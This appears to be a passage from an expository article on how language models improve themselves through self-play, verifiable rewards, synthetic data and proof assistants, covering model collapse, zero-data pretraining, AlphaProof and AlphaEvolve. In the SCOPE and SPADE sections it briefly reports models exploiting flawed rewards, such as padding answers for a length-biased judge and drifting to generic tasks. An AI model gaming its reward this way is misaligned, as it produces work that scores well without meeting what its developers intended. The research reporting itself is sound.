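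R-Zero's vote has a similar effect on final answers. Suppose a model answers 12 with probability 0.40, 15 with probability 0.35, and something else the rest of the time. Over many attempts, its most common answer will almost always be 12. Training the model to give that answer every time raises its success rate on the problem from 40 to 100 per cent if 12 is right, but lowers it from 35 per cent to zero if 15 is right. Sharpening therefore raises the average score only if the model's most common answers are right often enough.

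Under the sharpening theory, if the best response has a probability of one in a thousand, the model will need around a thousand samples to find it, and a response with zero probability will never appear. Methods that explore beyond the model's usual responses can reduce the number of samples needed in some cases. AlphaGo Zero's search could use the rules of Go at every step, whereas the model in the sharpening theory has only its own probabilities.

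### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

A reliable checker can pick out a rare correct answer that the model would never have preferred by itself. In principle, the model could then learn such answers and build on them, but researchers disagree about how often this happens in RLVR.

They test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Consider a test with one easy and one hard problem. Before training, a model solves the easy one 30 per cent of the time and the hard one 2 per cent. After training, it solves the easy one 90 per cent of the time and the hard one never.

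| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 5 | 46% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The model has improved greatly on the usual measure, which allows one attempt per problem, but it does much worse than before when allowed a hundred attempts, because it no longer finds the solution to the hard problem.

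Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that current RLVR mostly makes a model find solutions more efficiently, and that the base model limits what the trained version can solve. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

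Song and colleagues had seen the same effect in models trained on their own judgements of their answers. Over successive rounds, the chance of getting at least one correct answer rose when the models had only a few attempts, but fell when they had many. They suspect that the models failed to identify rare correct answers, so training made those answers even rarer.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model given many attempts can succeed by luck. Answers in the American AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By that standard, the trained models kept an advantage at every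 number of attempts. But luck cannot explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where a random guess almost never passes a set of tests.

Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks the base model had been bad at. On tasks it already did well, the range of problems it could solve grew little or not at all.

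The 2025 paper *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* suggests how new abilities might arise. The researchers taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model could then solve problems that combined more than two, and learning to combine operations also helped it on a different kind of task whose basic operations it already knew. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

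These results are compatible. Short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, while longer training on varied problems that require new combinations can help it solve new ones. But pass@k cannot show that a base model lacks an ability, since a model that succeeds once in a million attempts would also probably fail a thousand times in a row. Raising that success rate to one in two would, in practice, give the model a new ability. All these experiments used a program or a list of known answers to check the attempts.

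### Schaul's conditions for unlimited improvement

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired ability if it meets three conditions. Its feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what an observer outside the system wants, its experience must cover a broad enough range, and it must have enough computing power and capacity to learn. Schaul assumes that the last condition will be met in the long run and concentrates on feedback and coverage.

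Language is a promising medium because a model's outputs can become its next inputs and people can describe almost any task in words. Schaul proposes that models practise on "language games", each with rules for who writes what and a program that scores the players at the end. He prefers many narrow games to one game meant to teach everything, because a good scoring rule is much easier to write for a narrow game. A system could also learn to choose or invent its games.

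Absolute Zero does well on feedback but less well on coverage, because every task is about a short program that gives the same output each time. R-Zero can in principle generate questions on any subject. When Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to write mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on all three general tests, by less than one point each. R-Zero's weakness is feedback, because the majority vote matches the outside observer's standard less closely with each round.

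Schaul's conditions do not show that unlimited improvement will happen. A scoring rule that stays accurate for any task a system might invent would solve much of the original problem. Schaul identifies feedback that slowly drifts from what people want as a central risk. In 2026, researchers have tried to find feedback for tasks with no single right answer and to keep the problems a model sets from becoming less varied.

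### Learning from hints and rubrics

A vote works for mathematics because different attempts can reach the same number. Ten essays will never be identical, so a majority vote on essays makes no sense. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use hints instead. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint, and another, the Generator, answers with and without the hint. The Proposer earns more when the hint would have changed the Generator's original answer. To calculate this, the system takes each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer written without the hint, and finds the average fall in its log-probability once the Generator can see the hint:

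δ = average of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question, hint)].

If every token had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.25 with it, δ would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the hint made no difference, δ would be 0. The Generator then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint.

G-Zero trains without a separate judge, which reduces computation and means the models can't learn to fool one. But δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, whether or not the answer improves, so a persuasive false hint could score well. The researchers prove that the method works in a simplified setting, assuming the hinted answer is better most of the time. They also added hand-designed penalties for long hints and repeated questions, and they train the Generator only on the half of the pairs with lower δ, because large changes make training unstable. Their best reported gains are 3.7 points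 on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, and 5.2 on the 2025 AIME. The AIME gain shows some transfer from open questions to mathematics, but it is only one to two extra problems out of 30.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) keeps a judge but gives it information that the Solver lacks. A Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it, such as writing a summary, a plan or a long answer. A frozen copy of the original model also reads the article and writes a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. The Solver sees only the task and must search for the information. The judge marks each point as met or not, and the Challenger's reward is highest when the average mark is one half.

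| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on about 9,000 curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

The scores are averages over eight tests of research, planning, advice and creative writing. A different and stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers, so the gains don't come only from learning what the training judge scores highly. The trained models also scored 7.8 to 13.8 points higher on short factual questions, though they could search during these tests and had just practised searching a lot.

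Scores rose in all three rounds, but the last round added the least for every model. R-Zero's scores had also risen for three rounds before falling in the fourth. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the Challenger, improvement ended after the first round. They also had to block two shortcuts. The Challenger drifted towards generic tasks unrelated to its article until the judge began rejecting them. Because the judge tended to give longer answers higher marks, the Solver's answers kept getting longer until the researchers penalised length.

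Other judges have similar weaknesses. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, gave nine models pairs of answers in which the worse one was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, most chose the better answer about half the time or less. With a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 36 to 75 per cent and GPT-5.1 from 54 to 75. SCOPE has to write its own rubrics, and Kwan and colleagues found that the quality of these rubrics limited the system more than the marking did.

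### Keeping the problems varied

A model left to invent questions on its own tends to repeat the same few kinds. Yu and colleagues asked several leading models for 1,000 questions each and used a measure called the Vendi score to estimate how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while a collection of just 175 human-written instructions scored 20.0. Prompting a model with that collection raised the score of its questions to as high as 29.1, above that of the collection itself.

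They also report a plateau in another kind of self-training, in which models label problems for themselves. Over three rounds, the score of a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters rose from 45.3 to 50.6 per cent, and that of a smaller model rose from 37.1 to 40.3 per cent. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPICE* that closed self-play reaches such plateaus because errors in invented questions and answers accumulate, and because a problem-setter with the same knowledge as the solver cannot pose a real challenge. Their Challenger draws its questions and answers from 20,000 web documents that the solver cannot see. This method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a mixture of mathematics and general tests from 35.8 to 44.9 per cent, ahead of both R-Zero and Absolute Zero in the team's own comparison. Without the documents,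 the model improved much less. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses lighter guidance, showing an R-Zero-style Challenger up to five existing examples before it writes each question.

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes whole environments instead of single questions, and the same model then learns to act in them. Each environment is a Python program with a starting situation, rules for how it responds to actions, and a way of scoring. One program might run a word-guessing game with feedback after each guess, while another might imitate a set of office tools. Unlike XLand's language of goals, a general programming language can in principle describe any environment that a computer can run.

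SPADE also uses hints to find the right difficulty. The designer writes a hint for each environment, and its reward is the agent's score with the hint minus the score without it. If the agent scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.4 without, the reward is 0.5. The agent scores 0 both times in an impossible environment and 1 both times in a trivial one, so the designer gets no reward for either.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE averaged 5.3 points more than the best method using a fixed set of environments, across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. A separate run aimed at tool use raised the model's score on one test of agents by 13.9 points. These experiments used larger models and more varied tasks than most earlier self-play experiments, and the gains carried over to tests that were not part of training.

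The designer also writes the code that decides whether the agent succeeded. SPADE checks that this code runs, but code that runs can still reward the wrong thing. If a hint revealed such a flaw, the agent could score much higher with the hint than without it, and the designer would earn a reward for a faulty environment. Liu and colleagues also found that, to work well, the designer needed a memory of its earlier environments and a supply of documents from a large pretraining corpus. The model can code new environments, but it still gets many of its ideas for them from text it did not write.

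## Training a model from nothing on data it generates

R-Zero began with a pretrained model, and SPADE also drew on a large collection of documents. A theorem in information theory states, roughly, that a system that only reworks what it already has cannot end up with more information than it started with. One could argue from this that every self-improvement loop needs human data, but the theorem allows more learning than it seems to. In 2026, researchers tested how far a language model could get with no natural data at all.

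### What a closed loop cannot learn

Let W be a fact about the world, X the data a system starts with, and Y anything the system produces by processing X. The mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits that X provides about W. The data-processing inequality is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss, which takes one bit to specify, and X is a report from a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time. The report gives about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A model that wrote a million essays based on the report and trained on them all would still have at most 0.53 bits about the toss.

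A closed loop therefore cannot learn the height of a mountain if it started with no information about that height. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains that random numbers do not help because they have no connection with the mountain. But the inequality limits only closed loops. A system that can take measurements, or consult a checker that depends on W, receives information that was not in X.

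The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows them lacks only the time to work it out. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard information theory misses the difference between lacking information and lacking time to compute, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero's training program is short, and in principle anyone who ran it with the same random seed would get the same network. By the usual measures, the network therefore contains hardly more information than the program, although it takes up megabytes and plays superhuman chess.

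Their alternative measure, epiplexity, depends on how much computation the observer can afford. Consider every program P that runs within a time limit and assigns probabilities to the data X. The best of them minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

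Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updates all the cells at once, and the researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates from a random starting row.

| Rule | New state of each cell | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Everything, very quickly |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is on | Almost nothing |
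| 54 | Reversed if either neighbour is on | More and more as training continued |

Rule 15 merely shifts the row 48 places in 48 updates. Rule 30 is just as simple to state, but its results look random to an observer without enough computing power to work through every step. Rule 54 produces patterns that a model can partly predict by shortcuts, so there is a lot to learn. With rule 54, a few lines of code and some computing time produced rich training data without any new facts about the world. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

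### Model collapse

A loop can also lose information it started with. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show this happening when each model trains on the unselected output of the one before. The main cause is that each model learns from a limited sample of that output. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses a certain word, and each model generates 1,000 sentences for its successor. The first batch has a 37 per cent chance of lacking the word, and if it does, a successor that copies the batch's frequencies exactly will never use it. Rare items disappear first, and in this simplified case the models eventually generate only one sentence, over and over. Real networks add further errors because they cannot represent the data perfectly and their training is imperfect.

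The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better. Training on Wikipedia articles reduced it from 115 to 34. They then had the model write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this. Perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

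Old data can help even when its share becomes tiny. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data was added to the existing data instead of replacing it. To see why, suppose each model estimates people's average height from 100 measurements, then generates 100 new ones around its estimate, always with the same spread. Let v be the expected squared error from sampling one batch. If every model trains only on the newest batch, the errors add up, and the expected squared error after 100 rounds is 100v. If every model trains on all the batches so far, the hundredth batch is a hundredth of the data and adds v/10,000. The total is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65v, even though only 1 per cent of the measurements are real after 100 rounds.

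*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that adding real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. This is consistent with the error staying bounded, because the paper compares the mixture with the same amount of purely real data. Accumulated synthetic data does badly by that standard, since a hundred batches of real measurements would have reduced the squared error to v/100. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that a constant share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to keep models stable.

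Models that train only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if somebody selects the data, although the survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for such models. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. Without selection, the digits degenerated badly. When a verifier rejected poor images, the digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real ones.

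The verifier's accuracy limits how much the model can improve. Yi and colleagues analysed this for the simple problem of fitting a line to data. Suppose the true slope is 2.0, the model's first estimate is 2.6, and the verifier rejects points that lie too far from a line with slope 2.1. Repeated filtering and retraining moves the estimate towards 2.1, which is a big improvement, but brings it no closer to 2.0 than that. A model that started at 2.02 would get worse. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model reaches 2.1 but not where it ends up.

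### Proofs that self-training must degenerate

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, turns collapse into a general argument against runaway self-improvement. Let P now stand for the distribution of real data, Qₜ for the output of model t, and αₜ for the share of outside information in the training data of its successor. The successor learns to imitate the mixture

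αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

If αₜ is zero, a perfect imitation makes the successor identical to its predecessor, so nothing improves, while an imperfect one lets errors build up. If a model's average for some quantity is wrong by 10 units and αₜ is 0.1, the error shrinks to 9 and then to 8.1, apart from new sampling errors. With αₜ at zero, nothing corrects the average, and it drifts at random. Zenil argues that models must degenerate if αₜ shrinks towards zero, as he says it would in any system that improves itself with less and less outside help. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* likewise describes collapse as a loss of variety that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

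Zenil's definition of outside information includes the results of simulations and any outputs that an external verifier has approved. The argument therefore does not apply to AlphaZero's loop, because the rules decide the result of every game, however long the program runs without people. Nor would it apply to an AI that carried out its own laboratory experiments. A system can become independent of people without αₜ approaching zero, so autonomy does not imply collapse.

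Collapse also doesn't always follow when αₜ, the share of real data, approaches zero. Zenil assumes that each model trains on a new sample of fixed size, drawn partly from the real data and partly from the previous model. If each new height estimate instead uses all the earlier batches, the real share still shrinks towards zero, but the error stays bounded.

Zenil doubts that good verifiers will exist outside formal subjects, because a learned verifier can itself degenerate and a model can exploit a fixed rule of thumb. R-Zero's worsening labels showed that these difficulties are real, but a theorem about imitation cannot prove them insurmountable. The paper's revised version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, no longer claims that language models cannot produce new knowledge.

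### A generator, a learner and a universal machine

Zenil's proposed solution is to search for short programs that could have produced the data, because running a program gives a result that prediction alone may not. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) built a loop around running programs, although their networks learn by the ordinary methods that Zenil criticises.

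Training starts with two networks, a generator and a learner, both with random weights. The generator writes programs, a simple simulated computer runs them, and the learner predicts their output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, pictures and sound as sequences of bytes. The simulated computer is a universal Turing machine, so it could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Its language has eight basic instructions and ten abbreviations for common combinations. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even an untrained generator produces usable programs.

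One program from the experiment is +[.++]. The first plus sign adds 1 to a memory cell that starts at 0. The brackets repeat their contents while the cell is not 0, the full stop prints the cell's value, and the last two plus signs add 2 to it. The output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and a learner that has recognised the pattern can predict the rest.

Because the machine produces the correct next byte, the learner always gets accurate feedback. Choosing programs worth learning from is harder. A reward for difficulty would favour programs that print random bytes, which are as useless to the learner as the output of rule 30. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward the generator by

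r = |g · D(θ_past − θ_now)|.

Here g is the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the learner's error on the program's output would change if that weight increased slightly. θ_now lists the learner's current weights, θ_past lists its weights halfway through the training so far, and D scales each entry as the optimiser does.

Suppose the learner has just two weights, which have moved from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and ignore D. Then θ_past − θ_now is (−2, −1).

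| Program's output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a pattern the learner has been picking up | (−3, −1) | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Already mastered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Unrelated to recent learning | (1, −2) | −2 + 2 = 0 |

The generator then becomes more likely to write programs like the first. The system also replays old programs and makes small random changes to successful ones.

By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers and geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these among 164 million random programs, only arithmetic sequences such as the odd numbers. As the generator ran longer, its programs' epiplexity rose and new learners trained on them got better at predicting text, sound and images, so the generator was producing better training data.

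### Results on natural data

Neither network trained on any natural data, but the learner can attempt to predict any sequence of bytes. The researchers measured its error in bits per byte. Guessing all 256 values equally costs 8 bits, and perfect prediction costs none. These are the results for a learner with one million parameters:

| Data | Self-play | Self-play with shuffled rewards | Fixed random programs |
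|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| C program code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.93 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The paper's first baseline, the fixed random programs, uses the same language, so the large differences show that access to every possible program is not enough. However, the second baseline, which shuffles the rewards among the programs in a batch, preserved more than two-thirds of the improvement on text, code, melodies and DNA. Cowsik and colleagues stress how much worse the shuffled version is, but much of the gain seems to have come from other parts of the procedure, perhaps the replay and mutation of earlier programs.

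The second baseline trained learners on a hand-designed data source: strings from randomly generated grammars, which are sets of rules for building phrases from smaller ones. These learners did better than self-play learners on text and code, which have a similar nested structure, but much worse on images, music and speech, so self-play transferred more broadly.

The self-play learner also learned new tasks from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. After enough examples, it reversed strings and looked up entries in an invented dictionary almost perfectly. When shown pairs of numbers and their sums, it at first copied earlier bytes. It produced the last four binary digits of the sum correctly after about four examples, and the first four after about eight. Learners trained on either baseline failed most of these tests.

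### How far the scaling law reaches

For each kind of data, Cowsik and colleagues fitted the lowest loss L that they could reach with a given amount of computation C to the formula

L(C) = E + AC^(−α).

E is the level at which the loss L would eventually flatten out. A sets the initial size of the gap between L and E, and the exponent α (unrelated to Zenil's αₜ) sets how fast that gap shrinks. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the remaining gap.

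| Data | Exponent in self-play | Published exponents for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Sound (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C program code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

The exponents suggest that self-play improves at a rate comparable to ordinary training, but the comparison is rough. Storing the same images with their bytes in a different order lowered the exponent from 0.145 to 0.066. More importantly, the exponent doesn't determine where the loss levels off, so two systems with the same exponent could level off at very different losses, such as 4 bits per byte and 1 bit per byte.

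The small self-play learner had a loss of 5.34 bits per byte on ordinary English, compared with about 1 or less for large language models trained on text. Even a table of how often each character appears in English would give a lower loss than the small learner's. The larger self-play models had lower losses, but none had more than 25 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model.

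The DNA result is also less remarkable than its exponent suggests. The data uses eight symbols, a capital and a small letter for each of the four bases. A predictor that used only this fact would score 3 bits per byte, and one that also used the long runs of capitals and small letters would score little more than 2. The learner's score of 2.29 could therefore be reached without learning anything specific to biology.

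Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, such as the spelling of English words or the facts of history. Self-play can teach a model more universal structure but supplies no contingent information, and this gap raises E. For example, a learner could discover from programs alone that sequences often repeat, but not that Paris is the capital of France. This fits the data-processing inequality.

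Some natural data influenced the experiment. The researchers chose the learning rates, batch size and one other setting by the average loss on web text and DNA, and they settled on the reward after trying several others. Picking the best of 1,000 combinations conveys at most about 10 bits of information, far too few to teach the learner English, but these choices could still have steered training towards programs whose output happens to resemble text or DNA.

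Self-play may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training than as a replacement for it. A 24-million-parameter model that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of sound recordings to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For images, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. These figures exclude the computation used for self-play, which the researchers argue needs to be done only once because the same starting model served for sound, images and text. By the end of training, the model that started from random weights had nearly caught up.

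## AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve: improvement against an automatic checker

In the zero-data experiment, a simulated computer gave the learner exact feedback on programs, but few of those programs meant anything to people. A proof assistant gives equally exact feedback on real mathematics. Most of the work below uses Lean, a proof assistant and programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects the proof.

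Lean's rules are as strict as those of Go, but a program that learns by proving theorems also needs a supply of theorems to prove. Self-play in Go can reach every position from the single starting position, whereas each theorem in mathematics is a separate starting position, and the number of theorems is unlimited.

### Proof as a game for one player

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to Lean. AlphaProof's moves are tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved.

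One theorem is that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. A good tactic for proving it is to define p as the smallest factor above 1 of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If n is 4, for example, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5. Two goals then remain, to prove that p is prime and that p is larger than n. The proof is finished when no goals are left.

AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic, so short proofs score best. If two goals remain, one needing two more tactics and the other five, the position is worth −5 rather than −7, because only the longest branch counts. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

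A network with 3 billion parameters reads the goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. Those estimates guide a tree search much like AlphaGo Zero's. A Go player has at most 362 moves, whereas a tactic can be any piece of text, so the program samples a few candidates from the network and draws more in the positions it visits often. If it expects T more tactics after a move, the move's Q value is

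Q = γ^(T−1),

where γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.9, a move that leaves one tactic to go scores 1, one that leaves five scores 0.66, and one that leaves twenty scores 0.14. When several goals all need proofs, the search uses 1 − Q instead and so turns to the hardest-looking goal first. If that one is unprovable, work on the others is wasted.

### Where the theorems came from

People had written far too few problems in Lean to train such a system, so the researchers had a version of Gemini translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, producing several versions of each.

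| Stage | Material | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | Mostly human writing |
| Imitation | 300,000 steps from proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library | Human proofs |
| Supply of problems | 80 million Lean statements | Gemini's translations of about 1 million existing problems |
| Reinforcement learning | Proofs and disproofs | AlphaProof's own attempts, checked by Lean |

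The translator started from about 2,500 problems that experts had put into Lean by hand. It then practised on problems with known translations, and a version of AlphaProof that used little computing tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the expert's. Translations that passed became training data, so the prover helped to improve its own supply of problems. Translation used about 100,000 TPU-days of computing, more than the main reinforcement learning, which used about 80,000.

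On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right only 60 per cent of the time. These errors did little harm in training, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or refute, and Lean still checks the attempt correctly. In R-Zero, by contrast, a wrong majority vote trained the model on a false answer.

During training, a scheduling program favoured new problems and ones that AlphaProof solved only sometimes. It randomly chose whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each statement, and allowed more search after failures. The network's training data was nine-tenths successful attempts and one-tenth human proofs from Mathlib. By the end of training, few of the 80 million statements remained undecided, and the solve rate on problems kept out of training had risen steadily.

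### Practising on variants of one problem

When ordinary search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can generate a new set of training problems from it. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems, then writes more variants based on the promising ones. This produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements related to a single target problem. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on these statements and the target itself.

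| Computing per problem | Past olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The olympiad set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates. The result in the last row took a thousand times as much computing as the one in the second row and was about 15 points higher.

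At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five, after two to three days of practice on each. One was the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold.

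Both of the unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics, against more than 70 per cent in algebra and number theory. The translator also did worst in combinatorics, so the prover may have had less good material to practise on, though combinatorics may simply be harder to do in Lean.

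Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems draw on a known, fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones. They leave open how an AI could learn which concepts are worth adding. AlphaProof can keep extending its list of problems as long as there is funding for the computing, but every problem is a statement in Lean, and the system can output only tactics.

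### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

A checker can also give a score instead of a verdict. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices (square grids of numbers) the standard way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again to multiply the blocks themselves, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 the standard way.

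DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) was an AlphaZero-style program that could play only one game, in which it searched for better methods of multiplying matrices. The game starts with a block of numbers that encodes the matrix product. Each move subtracts a piece corresponding to one multiplication, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

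AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses a general language model, Gemini, to improve programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function. The system picks earlier programs from an archive and gives them to Gemini with their scores, and Gemini proposes an edit. The scoring function runs the edited program and scores it. The system archives high-scoring programs, along with some kept only because they differ from the others, and draws on them in later rounds.

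For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods. The program found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best for such matrices, 49, had stood for 56 years. AlphaEvolve also made one important component of Gemini's training software 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

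That last result is a small example of a model improving its own training process. But training that finishes 1 per cent sooner does not make the next Gemini better at editing programs unless someone uses the saved computing time to improve it. Gemini's weights also stay the same during an AlphaEvolve run. The improvements are in the archive of programs, and a person has to write a new scoring function before a run on a new problem can begin. AlphaEvolve can work on far more kinds of problem than AlphaTensor could, because Gemini could already write programs.

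### Matrix multiplication again, and a limit on scoring

Mathematicians compare methods for multiplying very large matrices by an exponent, ω, where multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations. Strassen's method gives 2.81, and applying AlphaEvolve's 48-step method repeatedly gives log 48 / log 4, or about 2.79. Human theorists had long since found other methods with lower exponents, reaching about 2.371 by 2024.

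In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces the two halves of the result. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and several researchers soon proved it again in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a separate account of it. The November paper shows that no method can do better, because a better one would make it possible to shrink certain networks, which test whether all the words in a list are different, below a size that another proof rules out.

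AlphaEvolve could not have established this second half, because its scorer runs one program at a time. Running programs can show that a good method exists, but not that every possible method falls short. A proof assistant can check a claim about all methods, and the exponent now has a proof in Lean.

The system was an unnamed internal OpenAI model, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026). How much people steered it on this problem is not public. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats a count of 377 results for OpenAI's whole October release, most of them from a single prompt.

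### Class groups and the Riemann hypothesis

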